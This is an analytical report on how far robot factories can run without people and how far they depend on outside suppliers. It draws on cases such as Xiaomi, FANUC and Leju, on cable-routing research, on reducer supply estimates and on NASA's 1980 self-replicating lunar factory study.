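None of these robot factories publishes the number of people on its line. Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing's Changping district is a useful comparison because the press has often called it a dark factory and there is a figure for its workforce. Xiaomi opened it in February 2024. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) reports that the factory cost 2.4 billion yuan, has 11 production lines and could make over 10 million devices a year.

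TechSpot repeated a claim that Xiaomi's factory can run 24 hours a day without people on the floor, but noted that the company's own video shows a handful of people in a monitoring room. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, made a narrower claim, quoted by New Atlas, that "100% of the key processes are automated". That figure doesn't show how many other processes there are, and neither does the 92% figure for the humanoid line in Foshan.

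Euronews (2026) reports an overall automation rate of 81% and about 220 workers on a 310-metre production line. The workers inspect phones, deal with anomalies and handle quality control. Huy Duc adds that people load components into the machines that mount them on circuit boards, and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment. Notebookcheck, whose reporter visited the factory, writes that technicians step in immediately when an alarm sounds.

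If all 220 people work at the same time, there is one for every 1.4 metres of line. If they are spread evenly over three shifts, about 73 are present at a time, or one for every 4.2 metres. Euronews reports that the plant makes roughly 600 phones an hour. Assuming these 220 people make all of them, each phone takes 22 minutes of labour with everyone working at once, or about 7 minutes with three shifts. The line is clearly not running without people, though this may be very little labour for a phone.

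The published speeds for the factory are also hard to reconcile. Six hundred phones an hour is one every six seconds, or 5.3 million a year without stopping, about half the stated capacity of 10 million. If each of the 11 lines ran at that speed, the factory could make 58 million a year, almost six times the stated capacity. Making 10 million a year works out at one phone every 3.15 seconds, close to the three seconds reported in New Atlas. All About Industries gives one phone per second, which would be over 31 million a year. None of these figures is a count of phones the factory has made.

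Xiaomi claims more complete automation for making parts than for assembly. At its newer air-conditioner factory in Wuhan, the injection-moulding and sheet-metal shops run without human intervention "under normal conditions", according to All About Industries. FANUC's factories show the same pattern. Robot joints may also be well suited to automated production. Wang (2026), in *World's First Automated Production Line for Humanoid Robot Joints Kicks Off Operation*, reports that the Chinese company Eyou opened an automated joint line in Shanghai in January 2026, with a designed capacity of 100,000 joints a year. At 25 joints per humanoid, that is enough for 4,000 robots a year, less than half the nameplate capacity of the line in Foshan.

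The Xiaomi figures give reason to doubt that any of the robot lines has an empty floor during normal production. A company that makes millions of nearly identical phones can spread the cost of automating a step over far more units than one that makes two robots an hour. If Xiaomi still employs 220 people on a line, the humanoid makers, with lower volumes and designs that change often, probably need a good deal of labour too. KUKA has the most credible claim to unattended assembly, because it makes an established type of product and its director described production after working hours, but the claim still rests on the company's word.

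| Plant | Product | Stated rate or capacity | Evidence of actual output | People on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUKA, Shunde | Heavy-load robot arms | One per 30 minutes | Reporter saw this rate in 2025; about 30,000 a year is for the whole plant | "Assistants"; number not given |
| Leju and Dongfang Precision, Foshan | Humanoids | One per 30 minutes; over 10,000 a year | None given; Leju sold 668 Kuavo and Roban robots in 2025, before the line opened | Not given |
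| Leju, Shenzhen | Roban 2 humanoids | Two hours each; 500 to 1,000 a year | None given | Not given |
| ABB, Shanghai | ABB's whole range of robots | Not given | None given | People work alongside robots; number not given |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | Walker S and Cruzr humanoids | One per 10 minutes; 10,000 a year | None given; opened September 2026 | Not given |
| PrimeBOT | Consumer humanoids | One per 2.5 minutes; 240 a day | 10,000 made by mid-November 2026, half of them in two weeks | Not given |
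| Xiaomi, Beijing | Phones | Over 10 million a year | Roughly 600 an hour; no yearly count | About 220 on a 310-metre line |

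## Where are people still needed in making robots?

Robots already do much of the repetitive work in robot factories, such as cutting parts, moving them and driving screws. People mostly handle flexible parts and events that nobody planned for in detail. This work may take only a few people, but the factory cannot run for long without them.

In his review *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, Yamafuji (2009) calls such leftover workers "a human island". He argues that even if machines do all the direct production work, a factory needs support staff to deal with faults and restart the line. After simulations and experiments on a pilot plant, he was confident that intelligent robots could take over this job too. Seventeen years later, dealing with anomalies is still one of the main jobs of the workers on Xiaomi's phone line.

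### Cables and other flexible parts

Cables are harder for robots to fit than rigid parts such as gears, because they change shape whenever something touches them. A robot that knows a gear's position can pick it up and fit it with the same movements every time. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SILO*, a study of cable routing by robots, that contact, gravity and slack can change a cable's shape suddenly, and that camera images alone are a poor guide to how it will move next. The robot therefore has to keep correcting its movements as it works. Engineers can build a conventional system that routes one kind of cable through one set of clips, but it needs a lot of manual tuning and tends to fail when the setup changes.

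Robot arms are hard to wire because their cables cross rotating joints. Each cable needs enough slack to let the joint turn, but too much slack can let it rub or catch. This is probably why people still did the wiring at FANUC in 2017, when about 80% of assembly was automated.

Other soft materials cause similar trouble. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) quotes Lou Lingtong, general manager of the sewing-robot company Aitu, who compares handling fabric to picking up tofu. Too much force deforms it, and too little fails to lift it. A robot trained on one material may also struggle with another.

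### Stoppages, repairs and tool changes

Many stoppages on an assembly line have trivial causes, such as a screw sticking in its feeder or a part arriving upside down. Yamafuji studied parts-feeding faults at seven plants belonging to seven companies and counts the short stoppages they cause among the most serious and frequent troubles in automatic assembly. A person can often clear such a fault in less than a minute. To do the same, a robot would have to identify which of many possible faults had occurred, reach the right place and remove the part without damaging anything. Each fault is rare, so programming a response to it is seldom worthwhile.

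Small faults matter more on a long line. Suppose that each station runs for *M* hours on average between faults that it cannot clear itself, and that these faults occur at random. The chance that *n* stations all run for *T* hours without one is

exp(−*nT* / *M*).

With *M* = 100 hours, a single station has a 55% chance of getting through a 60-hour weekend. For a line with 24 stations, one for each assembly process on Leju's line in Foshan, the chance is less than one in a million. For the whole line to have a 50% chance, each station would have to average about 2,080 hours between such faults, or 12 weeks of continuous running. Storing parts between stations helps, because the rest of the line can keep going for a while when one station stops. Still, the difference in these odds may be why FANUC can leave machining cells alone for a weekend but doesn't claim to do the same when assembling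 robot arms.

Planned maintenance is easier to automate than repair. A cutting tool wears out in a known place after a fairly predictable time, and many machine tools change their own cutters. For a repair, a technician first has to find out what is wrong, and may then have to remove covers, reach into a space designed for human hands, replace a part and test the machine. Xinhua notes that dust and reflections can disrupt a robot's cameras, and that continuous operation puts heavy demands on its cooling and the life of its components.

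Putting humanoids on the line can add to this work. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that a person has to swap the hands or tools of UBTECH's Walker S2 when it changes tasks. The company, which sells the robot on its flexibility, is developing a hand that can do several jobs.

### New models, inspection and the design of the line

Some newer Chinese lines can make more than one model. According to Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China*, Leju's line can switch between robot models without a complete shutdown. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reports that UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou can also switch quickly between its Walker and Cruzr robots. In both cases, engineers have already designed the grippers and fixtures for each model, written the programs and tested them.

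An entirely new model requires much of this work again. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that fully retooling an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. Car makers can justify this because they then produce the model for several years, but humanoid designs currently change faster. The American company Figure tested its Figure 02 robot at a BMW plant for 11 months and then retired the whole fleet, according to the company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. If a model lasts only a year or two, a manufacturer has good reason to use people, who can learn a revised assembly step in an afternoon.

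Machines inspect well when the test is a measurement, such as the diameter of a shaft or the current a motor draws. Judging whether a scratch matters or a joint sounds wrong is harder to automate. An inspection system that learns from images needs examples of defects, but a good factory produces few of them, and a new product has none at the start.

People also design the line. They decide the order of assembly, where each robot stands, how a gripper holds a part and what the line should do after an error. Few of them work on the factory floor, so counting the people there would miss most of them.

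### Labour per robot

Labour per robot is the total hours staff work in a year divided by the number of robots they make in that year. The table assumes each person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Plant | Staff | Robots a year | Hours per robot | Workers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, near Mount Fuji, 1981 | About 100 | 4,200 | 48 | Suppliers, service staff and probably the engineers who designed the plant |
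| Agility's RoboFab, at its target | 500 planned | 10,000 | 100 | Suppliers and service staff; unclear for engineers |
| RoboFab, at 60% of its target | 500 planned | 6,000 | 167 | The same |
| FANUC, Michigan, planned | About 225 | Not given | Unknown | Suppliers; unclear how many of the 225 would make robots |

RoboFab belongs to the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics. The figure of 100 hours per robot is a forecast, since Denain and Rivière estimate that the factory currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. They assume that 60% of the target is more realistic, which gives the higher figure in the table.

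FANUC appears to have needed half as much labour per robot in 1981 as Agility plans to need now, but the comparison is too weak to show whether labour per robot has risen or fallen. Humanoids have many more joints, and the 1981 production figure is uncertain. If FANUC actually made half as many robots, each would have taken 95 hours of labour.

Without an output figure, the job count at the Michigan site is little guide to how much labour each robot would need. FANUC (2026) announced that its American subsidiary would spend $90 million on a 78,000-square-metre factory and distribution centre, due for completion in late 2027. Press reports put the number of jobs at about 225. FANUC itself gives a total of more than 700 jobs for all its new American facilities since 2019. With 225 people, the site would have one worker for every 350 square metres, compared with one for every 13 at RoboFab.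 The site could be heavily automated, or much of the building could be a warehouse. FANUC describes the space as ready for a "potential expansion" of robot production and does not say how many robots it would make. To match RoboFab's 100 hours per robot, 225 people would have to make 4,500 robots a year.

The table leaves out the Chinese robot lines for lack of staff numbers. Vesti reports that people work beside the humanoids in at least one Chinese factory, UBTECH's in Liuzhou.

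Forecasts of mass production assume that labour per robot will fall sharply. Denain and Rivière estimate from battery and car plants that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, or 8 to 24 hours per robot. Scaling up RoboFab's planned staffing by floor area gives nearly 800,000 people, or about 160 hours per robot. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing is above the car industry's range and point to economies of scale. The fall is plausible, since a small new factory is a poor guide to a large mature one. But labour per robot would have to drop to between a seventh and a twentieth of RoboFab's level, and no humanoid maker has yet shown that it can do this.

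All these figures also omit people whose work a self-replicating system would have to do for itself. Suppliers employ people to make motors, reducers and chips. Construction workers build the factories, and Denain and Rivière estimate that each Tesla-sized plant requires about 2,000 workers to build. After delivery, somebody has to install the robot, program it for its job and repair it when it breaks.

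### Why unattended factories stayed rare after 1981

Like FANUC, the Yamazaki company ran a factory at night without people in 1981. *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a newspaper report by Hazelhurst from that November, describes the plant in Oguchi, which made machine tools. Six people worked on each of two shifts. After the second shift went home at midnight, the plant ran for eight hours with nobody on the premises. If a robot could not correct a fault, the computer shut down the line.

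Yamazaki used the same arrangement at its American subsidiary, Mazak, in Florence, Kentucky. The Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On* reports that the machine shop there ran from midnight to 8 a.m. with nobody in the plant. A machine that could not fix a problem itself shut down for the night. Mazak still employed people for intricate jobs that machines could not do.

The savings seemed large enough for unmanned factories to spread quickly. Yamazaki told Hazelhurst that it could supply one for about $20 million, and that a conventional factory would need 250 workers per shift. Replacing two shifts of 250 with 12 people would eliminate 488 jobs at a cost of about $41,000 each, which was probably no more than a few years' wages. General Electric, General Motors and Lockheed sent people to look. Yamazaki was selling these factories, so it probably overstated the savings, but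 even much smaller savings would have interested large manufacturers.

One explanation for what happened next is that keeping the last few workers was cheaper than automating their jobs. Leju's line shows how large the difference can be. At one robot every half hour and the 2025 price of about 308,000 yuan for a Kuavo, an hour's output sells for 616,000 yuan. If a tenth of this is profit and a technician costs 50 yuan an hour, the technician only has to prevent three seconds of lost production per hour to be worth employing. The benefit is smaller if the company can make up the lost production later, but the line would still have to be very reliable before the technician was a waste of money.

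A company can also automate for reasons other than removing workers from the factory. In 1983, General Electric spent $60 million automating dishwasher production in Louisville. According to the Los Angeles Times, the division employed about 1,500 people before and after, some of them retrained to look after the new equipment. A union official said that higher production and sales had created jobs.

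The other explanation is that machines could not handle variation. Yamazaki and Mazak succeeded at machining, where rigid pieces of metal sit in fixtures and a program repeats the same cuts. Companies that tried to automate the assembly of complex products had more trouble. General Motors rebuilt its Buick City site in Flint, Michigan, in the mid-1980s with a reported 260 robots, but the site had serious start-up problems and still employed thousands of people.

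Tesla made a similar attempt three decades later with its Model 3 electric car. In April 2018, after months of production delays, its chief executive Elon Musk wrote that excessive automation had been a mistake and that humans were "underrated". Tesla removed some machinery and gave more of the work to people. Musk later told investors about a robot that was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs. It often failed to pick up the soft mats or misplaced them, and Tesla eventually found it could leave the mats out.

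Low wages can't fully explain Tesla's case, because the company had already paid for the machines and urgently needed more cars. But low wages and variation in the work overlap as explanations. Engineers can often automate varied work if they spend enough on fixtures, sensors and programming, while a worker can adjust to a bent cable without any of these. Replacing the last workers was expensive largely because their work varied so much.

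### Does AI control remove the problem?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that AI would remove this cost. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they could not see or think, so people had to program every motion in advance. Machines under remote human control have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and have performed surgery, which suggests that the hardware was good enough but robots lacked competent control. If AI supplies that control, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces $30-an-hour labor pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

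Binder writes about future AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and he accepts that current systems are not close. Evidence from today's robots therefore cannot refute his argument, but it can show how much of the programming cost current AI has already removed and whether current AI can do the tasks that kept people in factories.

So far the economics are much less favourable than in his example. Xinhua reports that Aitu, whose robots separate and position fabric in garment factories, expects each robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. That is 13 times as long as six weeks, although many manufacturers would be happy with it. The robots separate one type of fabric successfully 97% of the time, but Lou said they could not run an entire production flow without people.

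Humanoids have mostly done simpler work. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) cites an estimate that companies shipped more than 22,000 of them in the first half of 2026, of which 12.8% went into smart manufacturing. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said his company's robots in car factories were limited to simple assembly and less efficient than people. They also needed retraining for each new task, which is another form of programming work. UBTECH said its Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker and hoped to reach 80% by 2027.

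One of the longest trials was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Assembly Magazine, Figure 02 robots ran there for 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. Figure aimed for 84-second cycles, with all three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of them. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* adds a target of zero human interventions and mentions only a few hardware failures. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, or about one every 150 seconds of running time. The robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the rest of the line.

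Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes how Figure's next model moved on to sorting parts for assembly at the same plant in 2026. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes a BMW manager saying of the company's humanoids that August that "they're still slower than humans". In the same article, Ben Armstrong of MIT argues that simpler machines could do many of these repetitive jobs for less money. If he is right, the trials show little about the tasks that have kept people in factories, because conventional automation could already have done the work.

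Some robots beat people at narrow tasks. Xinhua reports that the G2, an AI-controlled robot, tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. At an electronics manufacturer, it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!* (Wojciechowska, 2026) reports a success rate close to 100% during a six-day live stream from a factory. Wojciechowska names AgiBot as the maker, while Xinhua names PIABOT Robotics. These are company results, and eight hours is a short test of reliability. If errors occur at random, a robot that averages one every 2.7 hours has a 5% chance of making none in eight hours.

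Cable routing has improved quickly in the laboratory. The robot built by Tao and colleagues threaded a cable through one clip in 24 of 24 attempts, through two clips in 22 and through three in 18. The three-clip runs took about 87 seconds. A learning method from 2023 succeeded in 12 of 24 attempts, taking about 200 seconds, and a scripted robot in only 5 of 24. The comparison is not exact, because the new robot needed each clip's position in advance, whereas the 2023 method relied on a fixed type of cable.

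Other teams report broadly similar success rates on different tests. *Hierarchical DLO Routing with Reinforcement Learning and In-Context Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 92% success on long routing tasks. *CableVLA* (Teng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) raised success in simulation from 62.6% to 84.9% by giving the robot a sense of touch and predictions of the cable's shape. These rates are too low for a factory that wires robots without people. If a robot arm had 12 clips and each group of three succeeded 75% of the time, as in the test by Tao and colleagues, only 32% of arms would be wired correctly on the first attempt.

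In the most informative test, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*) installed a two-armed robot on a production line in an electric-motor factory owned by their employer, the South Korean robotics company Neuromeka. Machines there already wound the coils and welded the stators, but a skilled worker still inserted three flexible power cables into each motor and soldered them. The gap between cable and hole was only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. The robot took over this job for 5 hours and 10 minutes and completed it on 108 motors.

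The robot succeeded in 322 of 324 insertion and soldering operations, or 99.4%. Each motor has three such operations, so if the two failures were on different motors, 98.1% of motors had no failures. Over a full shift, the robot was about as fast as an experienced worker. It took 159 seconds per motor when nobody was in its way, and averaged 172 seconds when slowdowns and pauses for people nearby were included. Experienced workers took 141 seconds, but workers in Korea take a ten-minute break every hour, which raises their average to 169.

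This is good evidence that learned control can handle a flexible part at a useful speed in a real factory. It is weaker evidence that AI removes the work of programming. The robot needed less than 20 minutes of training data for each task, but the company spent over a year on development and installation. Engineers divided the job into steps, wrote a conventional program to run them in order, and used learning only where the parts varied. Kim and colleagues also tried a large general-purpose robot model, which they trained on the same small amount of data. On cable insertion it did worse than both their own system and conventional methods. That may change with larger models or more data, but in this factory the result depended on engineers working out the structure of the task.

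The cell also needed a worker every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors, and it ran unattended only between those visits. The run stopped three times, once because solder jammed in its feeder and twice because the operator forgot to load cables. The robot also twice registered a cable as fully inserted when it was not, and the operator found these faults during the usual quality checks. People had to correct something about once an hour. An automatic cable feeder would prevent the operator's mistake, but it could jam like the feeders that Yamafuji studied.

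Automating the soldering still saved labour. Before the change, one operator spent about 319 seconds per motor on coating circuit boards, soldering cables and checking the result. Kim and colleagues estimate that with the robot soldering, the same operator could complete a motor every 160 to 176 seconds, which roughly halves the labour per motor at this stage. They estimate the gain for the whole factory at about 5%, because soldering was one of many steps.

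Recovery from faults remains the least automated part of the work. After the trial, the team added software that detects eight kinds of problem, such as a missing cable or a foreign object on the table. It can retry a failed insertion, but if somebody has loaded the wrong motor or cable, the robot stops and waits for a person. The software makes unnoticed faults less likely, but somebody still has to be nearby.

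Experimental robots that learn during production also need people. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator watched every attempt and took over when the robot failed. Together they completed 98% of 1,009 attempts at three real tasks, although the robot's success rate on its own was low at first. Having one operator per robot saves little labour, but the operator's share of the work generally fell as training went on. If that continues, one person could look after many robots, and labour per robot could fall a great deal well before a factory could run for a weekend with nobody on call.

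## How much of a robot is made outside the robot factory?

An unattended robot factory would still rely on people in other factories, because robot makers buy many of their parts. If those suppliers cannot expand, faster assembly only uses up the parts sooner.

### What goes into an industrial arm

Robot makers rarely publish what they pay for parts. The available cost breakdowns come from analysts, suppliers and trade publications, and they differ a lot. *Why Are Robot Costs Transparent?*, an article by the Chinese robot maker Borunte, attributes 35% of the cost of an arm to reducers, 20% to servo motors (motors that measure and correct their own position), 15% to the controller, and 30% to the body and everything else. That 30% presumably includes castings, bearings and cables.

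Power Systems Design, a trade publication, puts motors, drives, controllers and reducers together at around 60%, close to Borunte's 70%. Estimates for reducers alone vary more. EVSINT's *Industrial Robot Reducer Comparison* (2026), a supplier's guide, puts them at 15 to 25% of the cost of parts. *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm best known for its work on semiconductors, puts them at only 14%, though they are still the most expensive item in its breakdown.

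Much of the gap between 35% and 14% could come from differences in what companies pay. According to a Chinese white paper cited by Asian Robotics Review, robot makers in China paid four times as much as foreign ones for reducers and twice as much for servo motors. If Borunte's split describes a Chinese maker whose arm costs 100 in total, a foreign maker would pay 8.75 instead of 35 for reducers, 10 instead of 20 for motors and the same 45 for the rest. Reducers would then be 13.7% of its total of 63.75, almost exactly SemiAnalysis' figure. The match may be luck, since it is unclear whose robots either split describes, but the example shows that price differences alone can cut a part's share of the cost by more than half.

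### What goes into a humanoid

Actuators, the units that move the joints, account for most of a humanoid's cost. An actuator contains a motor, a reducer or screw, bearings, and usually a sensor and some electronics. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of a typical humanoid's parts at $30,000 to $150,000, divided as follows.

| Group | Share of parts cost | State of supply |
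|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Plenty of motors and standard bearings; likely shortages of reducers, roller screws and magnets |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Plenty of cameras; likely shortages of force and touch sensors |
| Computers and control | 10–15% | Enough chips, but no standard platform certified for safety |
| Structure | 5–10% | Easy to buy from outside once designs settle |
| Batteries | 5–10% | Plenty, thanks to electric cars |
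| Wiring, cooling and the rest | 10–15% | Not rated |

Even at the low end of the price range, a robot's actuators cost $12,000 to $18,000. Car makers already use huge numbers of similar motors, bearings and battery cells, so a humanoid maker can use existing factories. Encoders, the sensors that measure joint angles, are also common, but McKinsey expects many to need substantial changes before they suit a walking robot. Force sensors are a bigger problem because other industries buy few of them and suppliers must calibrate them carefully with little automation.

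Magnets are a small part of a motor, but high-performance motors depend on them. The strongest kind contains neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China has about 90% of the capacity for processing these magnets. According to McKinsey, Elon Musk has said that a lack of magnets has affected production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid. Making the magnets takes about 12 complex steps after mining, and SemiAnalysis estimates that a new producer needs 5 to 10 years to reach high volume.

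### What FANUC and Unitree make themselves

FANUC makes the motors and their sensors, the electronics and many of the metal and plastic parts. It lists no factories for reducers, bearings, magnets, chips or cables, so it presumably buys them. InRobots, a dealer in robot parts, names Harmonic Drive Systems as a common supplier of the wrist reducers in FANUC robots, and Nabtesco and Sumitomo as suppliers for the larger joints. A dealer's website is fairly weak evidence, but this claim is consistent with FANUC listing no reducer factory.

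If FANUC bought only the reducers and made everything else, the parts it made would account for 65% of the arm's cost in Borunte's cost breakdown and 86% in SemiAnalysis's. Both figures are upper limits, because FANUC would still buy the magnets and copper wire in the motors, the chips in the controllers, and the metal for the castings.

It is harder to say how much of its robots Unitree makes itself. The company sells four-legged and humanoid robots, as well as components such as hands, arms and laser scanners. *Unitree Going Public*, an article in the newsletter China Tech Bite, says the company develops over 95% of its core components and has a "localization rate" of 85%. But a company can develop a motor and have another company make it, and a localization rate normally counts all parts made in the same country, whoever makes them. Unitree could reach both percentages while buying most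 of its parts.

Other Chinese makers rely on suppliers. Xinhua reports that KUKA's factory in Shunde gets its core components from companies a 10-minute drive away. Leju partners with a large car-parts supplier for actuators, according to McKinsey. With suppliers this close, a robot maker has little reason to make everything itself. The region may therefore have much higher closure than any one factory in it.

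### Following a reducer upstream

A reducer has few parts, but making one depends on a long chain of other industries. The strain-wave reducer, common in robot wrists, has three main parts. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside, and the plug presses the cup against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth on the inside. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint.

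The cup has to bend without cracking. Every point on it bends twice per turn of the motor, so at 3,000 turns a minute it bends 360,000 times an hour. A tiny impurity in the steel can start a crack, so the steelmaker has to control the composition closely and remove impurities from the melt. The alloy typically contains metals such as chromium, nickel and molybdenum, which come from separate mines and refineries. Other companies may then forge the steel and harden it in furnaces.

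Next, the reducer maker turns the steel on lathes, cuts the teeth on special machines, grinds the surfaces that must fit together and measures the result to within micrometres. The machines that do this need rigid cast beds, precise spindles and bearings, and electronic controls, which may well come from FANUC. The companies that build these machines need machine tools too. Because the supply chain makes machines that it also uses, an industrial economy can reach full closure even if none of its factories comes close.

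People work at every step. They run furnaces, set up gear cutters, replace worn tools, and work out why a batch fails inspection. Some of what they know takes years to learn. Nabtesco, which supplies nearly 60% of the reducers for medium and large industrial robots, made its first cycloidal reducer, a sturdier type for heavily loaded joints, in 1980. The Chinese company Leaderdrive started in 2003 and, according to SemiAnalysis, had made over 100,000 strain-wave reducers after 14 years. At six per arm, 100,000 reducers are enough for fewer than 17,000 robots, though SemiAnalysis presents Leaderdrive's progress as fast.

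### How many humanoids could existing suppliers support?

In their April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots the world's component makers could supply parts for. For each component, they divided the world's yearly output by the number one robot needs. Planetary reducers, for example, are used in heavily loaded joints such as the hips. The world makes about 3 million of them a year and a humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year.

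| Component | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 12 million | 12 (implied) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | – | – | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | – | – | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | – | – | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws, lead screws | – | – | 2,500,000 each |
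| Motion controllers | – | – | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | – | – | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring would not limit robot production even at much higher volumes. The world already makes 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year.

The calculation assumes that humanoid makers get the entire supply, but other robots and machines need reducers too. If each of the roughly 570,000 robot arms made in 2025 had six, the arms would have used 3.4 million reducers, almost a quarter of the world's combined output of cycloidal and strain-wave types. However, Denain and Rivière expect that their production figures for several other components are too low, because manufacturers publish little data.

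The ceiling also depends on the design. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. They put Tesla's current Optimus at about 50 actuators in each hand, while McKinsey gives 50 for the hands, plus 28 in the body. On either count, a similar design could need several times as many reducers as the simple robot. Most of the extra reducers would be tiny, so existing factories might not be able to make them. But a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse may need only a simple gripper, and better software can partly make up for simpler hardware.

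Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, which took only about 3% of the world's planetary and cycloidal reducers. Output could therefore grow about 30-fold, or double five times, before humanoids used the whole supply. SemiAnalysis says reducers are not in short supply, but they could still be the first component to run out as output grows.

Reducer makers would also expand. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. They find a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if robots suddenly became useful enough to cause a massive surge in demand, which would support 5 to 15 million a year. They assume the surge starts at the end of 2027 and estimate production three years later. If all the growth happened in those three years, reducer output would double every 7 to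 11 months. Some of the growth would probably come before the surge, so output could double more slowly than that.

McKinsey is less optimistic about strain-wave reducers. It describes them as structurally harder to scale than electronics because they need dedicated tools, measuring equipment and long qualification periods. Denain and Rivière reply in effect that reducers are easier to make than semiconductors, since factories work to micrometres rather than nanometres and need no clean rooms. Chinese makers also accept low profits and work close to their customers, which helps them improve quickly. EVSINT provides some support for this view, reporting that Chinese suppliers went from a negligible share of the market in 2018 to an important one by 2026. Both sides are probably partly right. Learning to make good reducers is slow, but a company that already knows how can build a second factory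 much faster.

Denain and Rivière mostly exclude robots that help build other robots from their estimates, and assume that ordinary people run the expansion. Their figures therefore indicate how fast human-run suppliers could grow. A robot factory that buys its reducers from such suppliers cannot grow faster than they do for long.

### Why the last few percent set the growth rate

Suppose a factory makes 95% of its own parts and can copy itself in a year if outside suppliers provide the other 5%, but they can provide enough for only 16 copies a year. Starting with one factory, there are 2 after a year, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. In the sixth year, the 32 factories could build 32 more, but there are only enough outside parts for 16. From then on, the total rises by 16 a year, to 48, 64, 80 and so on. If the suppliers' output instead grows by 10% a year, the number of factories will eventually grow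 at about 10% too. It will then take about 7.3 years to double, even though a factory with enough outside parts could copy itself in one.

Raising the factory's own share from 95% to 99% cuts its outside needs to a fifth, if its need for every missing part falls in the same proportion. The same suppliers could then support 80 copies a year. This allows about two more doublings before the limit takes effect, but growth is no faster afterwards.

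A stockpile of outside parts also delays the limit. With enough for 1,023 copies, one factory could double ten times, to 1,024. Stockpiling could work well for chips, which are small and light, but would be harder for parts that are bulky or that nobody makes in large numbers. Outside supply therefore limits growth only weakly at first, but strictly once the system is large compared with its suppliers.

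Automating assembly does not remove this constraint. KUKA's line would make 525,600 robots a year if it ran nonstop at one a minute, a speed its director considers possible in future. That is nearly as many arms as the world made in 2025. If each of these heavy-load arms had cycloidal reducers in only the three joints nearest its base, the line would need about 1.6 million reducers a year, almost 80% of current world output. KUKA would have to persuade its suppliers to build many new factories before it could use the extra speed.

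### NASA's self-replicating lunar factory

The 1980 NASA summer study is still the classic engineering treatment of closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981), based on the same work, describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and unpack to 120 metres across. Paving robots melt soil into a basalt floor. Mining robots dig around the edge and bring soil to two chemical plants, which extract metals and other materials. Machines then cast and laser-cut parts, other robots assemble them, and a roof of solar cells supplies the power.

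The factory was supposed to copy itself in one working year. Freitas and Gilbreath count this as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. According to the study, output could reach about a million tons a year in ten working years, or 20 calendar years, if all the factories cooperate.

The team assumed the mass and the replication time rather than deriving them. It chose 100 tons because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much, because some equipment would not work well if it were much smaller, and because the figure lay between those in earlier studies. It chose a replication time of one year as a trial value for similar reasons. It then estimated the mass and power of each subsystem and found them consistent with these choices. Freitas and Zachary call the numbers crude estimates and the design mainly a proof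 of principle, so the study is poor evidence that a real factory could copy itself in a year.

Its analysis of materials is more informative. For each chemical element, the team calculated an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil needed for one kilogram of machinery:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil in the study's data. A machine that was 1% copper would need 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.0000144), or about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The scarcest element determines how much soil the factory must process, because the same soil also yields the others.

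The team's design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to supply them all. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms would supply over 90% of the material by mass. Because the last few percent required so much more soil, the team suggested that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95% and import the rest from Earth. The imports would be "vitamin parts" such as chips and ball bearings, which today's robot makers also buy from specialists.

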